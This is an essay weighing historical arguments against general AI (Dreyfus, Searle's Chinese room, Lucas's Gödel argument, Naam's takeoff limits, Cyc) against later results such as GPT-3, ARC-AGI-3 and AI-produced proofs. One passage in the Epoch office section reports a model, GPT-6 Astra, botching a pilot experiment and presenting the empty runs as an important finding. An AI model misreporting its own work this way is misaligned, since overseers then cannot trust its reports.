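The last case is different because it was a revolt against symbolic AI. Rodney Brooks of MIT built insect-like robots that moved by reacting directly to their sensors. He then moved directly from these to Cog, a humanoid robot, with help from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Cog never came close to its goals. According to White, Dreyfus was disappointed that nobody connected with the project had published an account of the failure, and Dennett blamed a shortage of graduate students.

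Optimists reasoned that because AI had worked on one task, then a second, then a third, more of the same work would extend it to the rest. Dreyfus was right that this doesn't follow. But readers of his history could make a similar induction in the opposite direction, that because every promising method so far has stalled, the next one will too. His article concluded that there was no reason to think AI was making progress towards its goal, or even that the goal was possible. Strictly, this means only that the optimists had no good evidence, which is a weaker claim than saying there was evidence they would fail.

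### The death of speech recognition

The most recent example of a stall was speech recognition. This was awkward for Kurzweil, who had built speech software and cited it against Lanier as his best evidence that software improves. Fortner (2010) wrote in *Rest in Peas* that accuracy on conversational speech had stopped rising in 2001 at about 80%, compared with up to 98% for people, and that more data and faster computers no longer helped. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon had checked again in 2006 and found no change, and the Pentagon's research agency had moved its funding elsewhere.

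Fortner's explanation was that the programs guessed words based on which ones usually occur together. "Serve as the inspiration" is ten times as likely as the similar-sounding "serve as the installation", so a program picks the first. This is usually right, but the meaning of a sentence often depends on one unusual word, and such a program will replace that word with a common one. He thought more text couldn't solve this, because one estimate put the number of possible sentences at 10⁵⁷⁰ and Google's collection held a trillion words. Programs that analysed grammar had also stalled at roughly 80%.

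He concluded that AI in general faced a problem, because speech recognition and machine intelligence each seemed to need the other first. People had expected speech recognition to lead to intelligent machines, but leading researchers were now proposing to study how the brain understands language in order to get speech recognition.

The economics blog EconLog (2010) took up the claim and added a rule of thumb that technology has made less progress on more open-ended problems. One of its readers checked the original chart and found that the line Fortner had plotted ended in 2002. A second line, also for conversation, ran to 2004 and was still improving. Fortner had mentioned that the official tests had stopped, but a curve that ends a year after it goes flat is poor evidence of a nine-year plateau. The industry's reply, Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, said that one might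 as well declare aeronautical engineering dead because airliners can't take people to the moon. That comparison defends the technology's usefulness, which wasn't in dispute.

The plateau in speech recognition ended almost immediately. In 2011 Microsoft researchers used a deep neural network to replace the part of a recogniser that matches sounds to speech units, and errors on a standard set of recorded phone calls fell from 27.4% of words to 18.5%. In 2016 Microsoft's system got 5.9% of words wrong on another set of calls, the same as the professional transcribers the company had hired for comparison.

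Fortner was roughly right about the programs of 2010, but he mistook the limit of one kind of statistical model for the limit of statistical methods in general. Deep networks could make much more use of extra data than the models of the time. Human-level transcription also arrived years before anything that most people would call general AI, so it didn't require general AI.

### A trophy and a suitcase

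Common sense looked like a harder problem. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test for it, which he named after Winograd, who had used a sentence of the same type in the 1970s. In the best-known Winograd schema, a program is given the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" and has to say what is too big.

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", people take "it" to mean the trophy without noticing any ambiguity. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. The two sentences have the same grammar, so grammar can't settle what "it" refers to. A rule such as "choose the nearest noun" also fails, because it gets one version right and the other wrong. A reader has to know that an object fits inside a container only if it is smaller than the space inside, and infer that a failure to fit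 means either that the object is too large or that the container is too small. People score above 90% on such questions, compared with 50% for guessing.

A programmer could write a rule about containers in an afternoon, but it would not help with Winograd's own sentence, in which town councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" fear violence, or because "they" advocate it. The next schema would require different knowledge again. The sceptics saw the common-sense problem as an endless supply of facts too obvious for anyone to have written down.

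At a contest in 2016, the best program got 58% of 60 questions right. Nobody won the $25,000 prize, which required 90%.

Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-2 got about 71% on a standard collection of schemas in 2019, and GPT-3 got 88% a year later. OpenAI found that up to 45% of the schemas might have appeared in GPT-3's training text, but GPT-3 scored less than three points lower on the rest, so memorization explains little of the result. On a larger collection, filtered to remove schemas that could be solved through word associations, GPT-3 got 78% and people got 94%. GPT-3 had clearly learned a lot about the things the schemas describe, but some of its success on the original test came from statistical hints that the designers had tried and failed to keep out.

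### Why predicting text teaches so much

GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word, not to solve Winograd schemas, but learning to predict words is enough to teach a program something about containers. Suppose the training text includes the sentence "The trophy didn't fit because it was too big, so she went out and bought a larger ___". A program that has only learned which words tend to go together might favour "trophy", while one that has learned how objects fit inside containers will favour "suitcase".

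Training scores each guess by its surprise, measured in bits:

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gave to the word that actually came next).

If a language model gives the correct next word, "suitcase", a probability of 50%, the surprise is 1 bit. At 90%, it is 0.15 bits. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average surprise over hundreds of billions of words of text, including recipes, lawsuits, proofs, love letters and computer programs. Any skill that makes some of that text easier to predict lowers the average, even a skill the developers never thought about. Deep Blue's designers, by contrast, had a target that rewarded only chess.

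In 2020, OpenAI researchers tested how far this went by giving GPT-3 tasks in plain text, with zero, one or several examples. They did not change the model's weights between tasks.

| Task | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 64% | 68% | 71% |
| Last word of a story passage | 76% | 73% | 86% |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 77% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Adding three-digit numbers | 34% | 66% | 80% |
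| Adding five-digit numbers | 0.7% | 3.5% | 9% |

On trivia, the score of 71% beat the 68% achieved by the best comparable system that developers had trained specially for the task. The previous record on the story passages was also 68%. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that each new ability needs a new program.

The researchers searched GPT-3's training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions they had tested it on and found only 17, so it was mostly not reciting sums it had seen. But it nearly always failed to add five-digit numbers, whereas a child who has learned to carry digits can add numbers of any length. GPT-3 had learned something that worked on new sums but was much less general than the child's method.

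By 2025 the same approach, with reinforcement learning added, earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In 2024 Google DeepMind had entered systems specialised for mathematics. People translated the problems into a formal language for them, one solution took three days, and they earned 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score. In 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each earned 35 points. They read the problems in English and worked within the contestants' limit of two four-and-a-half-hour sessions. Google had given its model extra training on mathematical solutions, so the label "general-purpose" may not fully fit it. OpenAI said that its model used no methods specific to the contest. A few weeks later, the company's general-purpose models scored higher than all but five of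 the 330 human contestants at the informatics olympiad.

Results from games are similar. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months the best models went from struggling to win *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game, to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

### Covering many tasks and coping with new ones

A model can be good at many tasks for two different reasons. It may have broad coverage, meaning its training included so much that few requests are really new to it. Or it may have transfer, meaning training on one task improved its performance on another. A model trained on a million contracts and a million proofs might handle both even if learning one didn't help with the other. The difference needn't concern someone who wants a contract checked, but it matters a great deal to the argument about general AI, because a system that relied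 on coverage alone could not handle tasks outside its training data.

Developers mostly apply reinforcement learning to mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers, so it is a good way to test whether narrow training improves other abilities. Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 open models in 2025 and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics hadn't improved much at other tasks. They then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone, using different methods. The copies trained by reinforcement, which tried problems and got rewards for correct answers, also got better at other kinds of task, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at them.

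Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues, also in 2025, used reinforcement learning to train models on six subjects. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved readily with training on other subjects, while logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables needed training of their own. Cheng's group suggested that this was because the first three subjects were already common in the pretraining text. Chuxuan Hu and colleagues concluded the same year that gains carry over inconsistently and can vanish when the new subject calls for a different pattern of reasoning.

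Together, the three studies suggest that reinforcement learning teaches habits, such as checking a result or trying another approach, that are useful wherever a model already has the relevant knowledge. Reinforcement learning helps less where that knowledge is missing. All three studies used open models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so they may understate the effect in larger models.

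### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to exclude any tasks that a system's training has already covered. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes the latest version, a set of abstract turn-based games that use no language or outside knowledge. A player has to discover both the aim and what the controls do. People can solve all of the games.

When the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got 0.37%, as The Decoder reported. The scoring makes failure look worse than it is, because it squares a model's efficiency relative to people:

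score for a level = (actions a person needs / actions the model needs)².

A model that takes ten times as many actions as a person to finish a level therefore gets 1% for that level. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Strict scoring doesn't fully explain these results, because the models mostly didn't understand the games.

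GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% came only four months later. Many news stories compared its other score, 99.9%, with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own coverage did too. But Sol had taken the test in the standard set-up, so the fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large jump.

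ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The organisers had wrongly expected the number of actions to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games. Astra also invented a shorthand for each game to record where the objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next.

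This is the best evidence so far that a language model can handle tasks it hasn't met before. But ARC Prize points out that the evidence is limited, because the games are small, always respond the same way to the same move, and have a fixed goal. It doesn't regard Astra as AGI. Developers also had six months to study the public examples, so Astra may have been familiar with the format, though not with the particular games.

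Models did worse on other tests from 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) describes a test in which models repeatedly played *Earthborne Rangers*, a complicated board game, and showed little sign of learning from experience. The test predates Astra, so the result may already be out of date. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. Models have produced new results in mathematics, so they aren't confined to repeating what they have read. But an idea in machine learning is harder to judge than a proof, because an experiment can fail for many reasons that have nothing to do with the idea.

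### Robots

Robotics has little training data because the internet has no large collection of recorded hand movements, so robots had to get their general knowledge from other kinds of data. In 2023 Google DeepMind took a model pretrained on images and text from the web and trained it further on robot data. The resulting model, RT-2, succeeded in 62% of trials with unfamiliar objects, surroundings and instructions, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which had learned mainly from robot data.

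RT-2 showed transfer in the strict sense, since training on web pages made a robot arm more useful. But its developers noted that it had learned no new motions from the web. It could pick out an object it had never handled because it had learned from web pages what the object looked like, but it moved only in ways it had learned from the robot data.

More varied training data help robots work in new places. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence trained a robot in about 100 homes and other settings. The robot then did chores in a new home almost as well as a version that had trained in that home. Long jobs remained hard. At the end of 2025, the winner of a contest with 50 simulated household tasks scored 26%, including partial credit. Robots may well have improved since, but at that point they fit the old pattern of narrow, laboriously acquired skills much more closely than chatbots did.

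### An ordinary office

In the autumn of 2026 Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It graded the models against the standard for employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

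In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented this as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphics but produced a chart with far too much information. But it drew basic charts well enough that Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

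In a second round in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

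Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. The 17-point gap between them on office work means that benchmark scores leave out something that matters there. Differences between subjects don't seem to be the main reason for the gap. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the index for the previous versions and finds that Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. These differences are modest compared with those of a champion chess program that couldn't play draughts.

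The models at Epoch mostly lacked judgment about which things matter, and they got more right when somebody had defined the task clearly. Dreyfus's fourth kind of task requires much the same judgment, because the hard part is to find the structure of the problem and separate what is essential from what isn't. He was wrong that no digital computer could make progress on such tasks, but he identified a skill that models still had trouble with 61 years later.

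### Should anyone have trusted the induction?

Dreyfus accurately described the older programs, including SHRDLU, the expert systems and Deep Blue, and building more of them would not have produced a general system. GPT-3 came from a different method, not from combining a chess program, a quiz program and a spam filter, and the earlier successes contributed very little to it.

His history was much weaker as a guide to methods that nobody had properly tried. Suppose someone in 2012 counted four approaches that had started well and then stalled, and knew nothing else about AI. A standard formula for such cases, Laplace's rule of succession, gives the next approach a chance of (4 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 83%, of stalling as well. The chance that the next five would all stall is

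5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8 × 8/9 × 9/10 = 1/2.

So even judging by the record alone, any particular new method will probably fail, but there is an even chance that at least one of the next five will succeed. These numbers are only illustrative, because it is debatable what counts as a separate approach and the rule treats all approaches as alike.

Hubert Dreyfus had good reason to know that the stalled projects differed from neural networks, because he and his brother Stuart had contrasted two schools of AI in an earlier essay, one that used logic and one that used statistics. The stalled projects all required people to work out in advance what the machine would need, whether rules, facts or reflexes. Neural networks get most of this from data. If the older programs failed because nobody could write common sense down, as Dreyfus had argued for decades, their failure is weak evidence about programs that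 don't need it written down.

Still, a sceptic in 2012 could reply that neural networks had disappointed people too, in the 1960s and again in the 1990s, and that the new ones were as narrow as Deep Blue. The network that won the ImageNet contest that year could only name what was in a photograph. Anyone who called it the first step towards general AI would have been guessing, though correctly. The evidence that one network could learn many tasks, and that its errors fell predictably as it grew, didn't exist until 2020.

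## Arguments from philosophy and mathematics

Some sceptics thought no amount of engineering would produce general AI. They argued from the nature of programs, from a theorem in logic or from the mathematics of hard problems, and most of them would have held the same view whether Watson had won or lost.

Events can count against an argument from philosophy or mathematics only if the argument rules out something people could observe. For example, a good translation program refutes the claim that no computer will ever translate Chinese well, but not the claim that no computer will ever understand Chinese.

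### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of writing in Chinese, a language he can't read. He follows rules in English for matching one set of Chinese shapes with another, and passes the resulting shapes out of the room. Unknown to him, the batches contain a story and questions about it, and the shapes he passes out are answers as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Since a computer running a program does only what he does, Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

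Searle meant this to cover SHRDLU, the chatbot ELIZA and any other program that simulates thought, however well. He accepted that machines can think, because he counted brains as machines. In his view a thinking machine would need "internal causal powers equivalent to those of brains", and no program has those just by being a program.

In his Chinese room argument, Searle assumes that the room's answers are perfect. The argument therefore doesn't depend on how a program performs in the Turing test, which GPT-4.5 has passed.

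Kurzweil replied that understanding belongs to the whole system, but Searle had already answered this in 1980. He argued that if the man memorised all the rules and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still know no Chinese. The chapter that Alan reprints adds that a system that could really answer the questions would have to be about as complex as a brain, and that the man would need billions of notes, so the setup is not as simple as it sounds.

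The language model GPT-3, for example, does about 350 billion additions and multiplications for each word or piece of a word it produces. A person doing one calculation a second would take about 11,000 years to produce one. Few people can have reliable intuitions about what such a process does or doesn't understand. Kurzweil's reply therefore weakens Searle's intuition, but it doesn't show that the process understands, because size alone doesn't explain where understanding would come from.

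Other writers turned doubts about machine awareness into forecasts about ability. In Scientific American's *In the Year 9595* (January 2012), Michael Shermer recalls asking David Ferrucci, who led the Watson team, whether Watson knew it had won *Jeopardy!* Ferrucci said yes, "Because I told it that it won." Shermer took this as a joke about how far computers were from self-awareness, and judged that AI was centuries away from matching human intelligence. His other reasons included how little scientists understood even a worm's nervous system. But the reasoning from awareness to ability depends on the premise that a machine must be self-aware to do what people do, which is false in Searle's room thought experiment.

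### Gödel's theorem

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas did deny machines an ability. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, wrote that a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931 seemed to him to prove that minds can't be explained as machines. His argument goes like this:

1. Take a formal system S, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. Suppose S is consistent, so it never proves both a statement and its opposite, and that it can do simple arithmetic.
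2. Gödel showed how to write a formula G in S that amounts to "S cannot prove G".
3. If S did prove G, it could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts G. A consistent S therefore can't prove G. That is exactly what G states, so G is true.
4. Any machine is a formal system in physical form, so any consistent machine that can do arithmetic has a formula G that it can't prove.
5. People can see that G is true. So no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

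The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994, and suggested that the brain uses physical effects that no computer can simulate. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, if Lucas was right, nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as people, even in principle.

The standard reply concerns step 5. What people have actually proved is

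if S is consistent, then G is true,

and S can prove that too. What S can't prove is its own consistency. A person beats the machine only by seeing that S is consistent, and if S describes all of that person's own mathematical reasoning, there is no reason to think the person can. Krajewski (2020), who argues against both Lucas and Penrose, counts it among the real consequences of Gödel's work that we can't prove ourselves consistent. Even expert judgment about consistency fails. Gottlob Frege, one of the greatest logicians, spent years on a logical foundation for arithmetic, and Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902.

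In practice the argument rules out almost nothing that anyone could observe. A system that captured a mathematician's abilities would be so complicated that nobody could write out its G and test it. Real AI systems also make mistakes and contradict themselves, as people do, and the theorem does not limit what an inconsistent system can assert. Alan Turing pointed out in 1947 that nobody should expect a machine to be both infallible and intelligent.

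Penrose looked for visible signs of the ingredient he thought computers lacked. His 1994 book shows a chess position in which White can easily draw by staying behind a wall of pawns. Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, captured a rook instead, which opened the wall and lost the game. This was a fair criticism of Deep Thought, but programmers could fix such blunders without any new physics.

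### Relevance and bodies

Dreyfus's objection was more about what machines would do. Marvin Minsky had thought that a few million facts would give a computer common sense. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, replied that the real difficulty was knowing which facts matter in a given situation, not storing them. One version of this is the "frame problem", in which a program has to work out which of its stored facts may have changed when something in the world changes. For example, opening a window may change the temperature of a room but not the number of chairs.

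Minsky proposed "frames", which describe typical situations, such as a birthday party, and list the facts normally relevant to them. But a program has to identify the situation before it can select the right frame. To do that, it needs another frame that specifies which clues are relevant, and so on without end.

Exceptions make this worse. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey, past results and competition. Occasionally other facts matter, such as the horse being allergic to goldenrod or the jockey having just had a fight with the owner. People can see that such a fact matters when they come across it, though no list would have included it.

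Dreyfus thought that newer approaches avoided the problem instead of solving it. Brooks's robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings. Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote the program Pengi to play a video game, and they decided in advance everything that could matter in the game.

Dreyfus's own account drew on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. A teacher in a warm classroom feels drawn to open the windows and doesn't notice the chalk dust in the corners. This happens without searching a list of facts about the room, because experience has changed how the room looks to the teacher. For a mechanism, Dreyfus turned to the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who found that when a rabbit learned a new smell, its patterns of brain activity for all the other smells shifted as well.

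Dreyfus argued that even a perfect model of this process wouldn't be enough, because what matters to people depends on their bodies, needs, pleasures, pains and culture. A computer would need a detailed model of all of these. He wrote that the super-computers Kurzweil imagined, with their models of bodies and brains, "haven't a chance of being realized in the real world".

His case against hand-written rules has held up very well. The claim about bodies has not, at least as a prediction about what machines can do with text. A transformer learns to judge relevance. For each word it gives every other word in view a score s, then turns the scores into shares of its attention:

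share of word j = e^(score of word j) / (sum of e^(score) over all the words).

If three words score 4, 1 and 0, they get about 94%, 5% and 2% of the model's attention. Training sets the weights that produce the scores, and the model repeats the operation through many layers. A model that reads about a horse's allergy and, forty pages later, about goldenrod beside the track can connect the two directly, without first identifying the type of situation, so the regress doesn't arise.

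Training a neural network has something in common with the process Dreyfus admired in rabbits, because each example slightly changes weights that the network also uses for everything else. Dreyfus also suggested in a note that Freeman's model needed reinforcement learning. He saw part of the solution, but thought it would work only in a creature with a life like ours.

AI models still have the weakness Dreyfus identified, but to a lesser degree. Tests at Epoch AI showed that they misjudge what matters in longer tasks.

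### A charge of blind faith

In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2012), Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello mainly criticised people who believe in the Singularity, rather than the machines. Fideism is belief held on faith, with little or no evidence. They considered an argument that the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965 and the philosopher David Chalmers later refined. Its premises are that people will create human-level AI, that this AI will create smarter AI, and that the smarter AI will create superintelligence. The conclusion that superintelligence will exist follows from these premises, so they asked whether anyone had good grounds for accepting them.

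Some writers argued that it isn't certain that people will create human-level AI, because the human mind might be able to compute things no ordinary computer can. This is logically possible, but hardly any forecast is certain in that sense. They also thought the possibility serious enough to count as a reasonable doubt. Whether it is depends on how seriously one takes arguments like Penrose's.

They then asked whether the premises were at least probable. They wrote that AI had begun with Aristotle's logic and that over two thousand years later no machine could solve problems as well as a mediocre novice programmer. They conceded that this "isn't much of an argument". They also complained that nobody had explained what superhuman intelligence would consist of. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, whose reply appears with the chapter, suggested a minimal version, a machine that passes the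 Turing test and runs much faster than a person.

Bringsjord and colleagues said that the singularity might still happen, so its arrival wouldn't refute their claim that people believed in it for bad reasons. But they supported their case with observations about AI that can be checked. They wrote that a sharp toddler was far better at conversation than any computer. They also wrote that no computer could take the mathematical definition of an arbitrary function on the whole numbers and write a program to compute it, even when the function was simple enough for an introductory class. Vinge suspected that computers of 2012 could already do this about as well as people.

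Language models now write such programs routinely, and they converse at least as well as a toddler. The claim about programming is still true if "arbitrary" is taken literally, because mathematicians can define functions that no program can compute, but human programmers can't write programs for those functions either. The paper allowed a full century for the singularity and still considered human-level AI "highly unlikely". Little more than a decade later, computers could do both of the things it had given as examples of what they couldn't do.

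### When each step is harder than the last

The novelist and technologist Ramez Naam told Gizmodo in *Is it time to give up on the Singularity?* that he was completely convinced machines could in principle become smarter than people, but thought this was much harder and further off than enthusiasts believed. His best-known argument was against a sudden takeoff in which an AI improves itself to godlike intelligence almost at once. SelfAwarePatterns' *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014) discussed this argument when it came out.

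Naam's reason was that interesting problems tend to get harder much faster than they get bigger. gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Naam's example of computational chemistry, which is still hard although a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than in the 1950s. Naam calculated that if designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of effort, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

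He seems to have reasoned that an AI of intelligence 2 supplies 2 units of effort, which produces an intelligence of √2, or about 1.41. But by the same rule, a team of intelligence 1 could never have built an AI of intelligence 2. Gwern makes the simpler objection that the AI could copy itself and get a successor as intelligent as itself.

A follow-up post by Naam starts from the assumption that a team of intelligence 1 *can* build an AI of intelligence 2. Here is one way to work that out. Building the first AI takes 2² = 4 units of effort, so a designer of intelligence N can supply 4N units, and

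intelligence of the next AI = √(4N) = 2√N.

The middle column of the table follows this rule. In the last column, computing power also doubles with each generation, and effort rises in proportion.

| Designer | Intelligence, same computers throughout | Intelligence, computing power doubles each generation |
|---|---|---|
| Human team | 1 | 1 |
| First AI | 2 | 2 |
| Second AI | 2.83 | 4 |
| Third AI | 3.36 | 8 |
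| Fourth AI | 3.67 | 16 |
| Eventual limit | 4 | none in the model |

With the same computers, self-improvement fades as Naam expected. But he assumed fixed resources, and gwern objects that a capable AI could get more. The last column shows how much the result depends on that assumption. Somebody still has to pay for the extra computers, and the doubling has to stop eventually.

The middle column also assumes that each generation starts its design work from scratch. Suppose instead that work accumulates, that reaching intelligence N takes N² units of work in total, and that an AI of intelligence N does N units of work a year. Its intelligence then rises by half a unit every year, without slowing down or exploding.

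*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) covers all these cases with one equation for the growth of an AI's capability A:

dA/dt = k × A^r.

Growth is steady if r is 0 and exponential if r is 1. If r is above 1, A becomes infinite at a definite date. No real quantity does that, but the equation might describe part of a very fast rise. The paper then adds that improvement comes in rounds that each take time, a constraint that favours Naam. If the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If no round can take less than a month, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite.

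Mathematical results about hard problems are also less informative about practice than they seem, because they usually concern solving the worst case exactly. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is a classic hard problem, yet by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the best possible. Small advantages can also add up. By gwern's calculation from 2016 ratings, the chess program Komodo would score about 94% in single games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, but win 99.8% of five-game matches.

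Naam had a good argument against an overnight intelligence explosion, but it does not bear on whether AI can reach human level, because people face the same hard problems.

### The conjectures of 2026

Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, inferred from these results that people able to push forward the boundary of hard problems "need never fear for lack of work". His reason, in a passage that gwern quotes, was that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers.

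That boundary moved quickly in 2026, largely because of AI. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

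By July 2026, the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture says that if a set of polynomial formulas passes a certain test on its derivatives, other polynomials can always undo it. A counterexample passes the test but sends two inputs to the same output, so anyone can check it with some algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that a brute-force search was very unlikely to find this one.

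Searching for examples can't settle every question. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the fastest possible way to multiply two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, November 2026). Many experts had expected the exponent to be 2. A proof like this has to rule out every faster method, including those nobody has thought of. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same month also covers infinitely many cases.

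These results are strong evidence against any prediction that computers would be confined to routine mathematics. Mathematicians took part in some of them, so the results don't show that AI can do without people. But a sceptic who expected original proofs to need some non-computational insight now has to explain how these proofs were produced.

These computer-checked proofs have no bearing on Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem. Each proof is a derivation inside a formal system, and the theorem is about formulas that the system can't derive. For the same reason, his argument would have gained no support if AI had failed at every famous conjecture for another century.

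### Understanding and consciousness

Language models are probably about as close to Searle's Chinese room as any system engineers will build, and philosophers still disagree about what, if anything, these models understand.

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a version of Searle's argument that did make a prediction. They imagined a highly intelligent octopus that taps a cable between two people on separate islands and learns to imitate one of them. When the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice, because it has encountered only the words and never the things they refer to. Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on GPT-2, which wrote nonsense. Current chatbots give sensible advice. Their training text contains a lot about bears and sticks, so the argument may still hold for a system that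 has seen very little text, but it predicted poorly what models trained on vast amounts of text could do.

Evidence from inside neural networks suggests that they may do more than match symbols blindly. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board. They found that the network had built an internal record of which pieces were where, and when they altered that record, its choice of moves changed to match. Searle could answer that a record of a board is only more symbols.

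Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argued in 2023 that a model's words can refer to real things without a body or a camera, because its training connects it to people who use those words to talk about the world. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever went further in 2025 and argued that the best language models have beliefs, desires and understanding. Murray Shanahan, who had worked on the frame problem for years, was more cautious. He argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't have beliefs in the full sense because it can't check its words against the world, though a model built into a robot might come closer.

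The best defence of Dreyfus today is probably that language models learned what matters from text by people with bodies, needs and cultures, and could not have developed that sense of relevance alone. On this view, their success bypasses his objection about embodiment without refuting it, but the difference doesn't matter to someone who wants to know what AI can do.

Other philosophers still argue that AGI is impossible. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argued this in a 2022 book, because nobody can perfectly model a system as complex as the human brain and nervous system. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they show only that AGI is impossible in practice with today's mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith's argument also depends on the premise that general AI has to model the brain, which Allen and Greaves had already relied on with poor results.

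Consciousness is harder to settle, because a model trained on human writing will produce text about feelings whether or not it has any. In 2023, Chalmers estimated that the language models of the time had less than a 10% chance of being conscious, but he thought it reasonable to put the chance of conscious successors within a decade at 25% or more. Searle's answer would depend on whether a machine had the causal powers that produce a mind in the brain, but he never identified those powers precisely enough for anyone to test a machine for them.

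## Evidence from projects that set out to build general AI

Some optimists thought they knew roughly how to build a general mind, so they argued that the date depended mainly on money and effort. Douglas Lenat wanted people to type common-sense knowledge into a computer, Ben Goertzel wanted several kinds of program to share one store of knowledge, and Jeff Hawkins wanted to copy the working principle of the brain's cortex.

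### Cyc

Lenat got his plan from the failures of two earlier programs. In the 1970s, his Automated Mathematician started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb. It rediscovered ideas such as prime numbers, then stopped finding interesting ones. Its successor, EURISKO, could also create new rules of thumb. It won a tournament of simulated space battles in 1981 with a lot of help from Lenat, but eventually it stopped finding interesting ideas too. Lenat concluded that people keep having ideas because they know a huge number of ordinary things and can draw analogies between them, and that a program would need the same knowledge.

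He started Cyc in 1984 to supply it. Lenat (1995) gives samples of what the staff entered. A person has to be awake to eat. Half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. The staff wrote such facts in a formal language, with rules like

if x is a human, then x is mortal.

Inference programs chained the rules together. Many rules held only by default, so Cyc treated a bird as able to fly unless it had information that the bird was a penguin. Each statement belonged to a context, because "Socrates is alive" was true in 420 BC and is false today. General logical search was far too slow for this reasoning, so the staff eventually wrote more than a thousand specialised reasoning programs.

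Lenat meant typing in knowledge to be only the first stage. Once Cyc had enough knowledge to interpret ordinary text, it was supposed to learn by reading, and to read better as it learned more. In 1990 he expected this to happen by 1995, and in 1995 he expected it within ten years. In 2001, when Cyc had 1.5 million assertions, he thought volunteers on the internet would bring it to 100 million by 2007.

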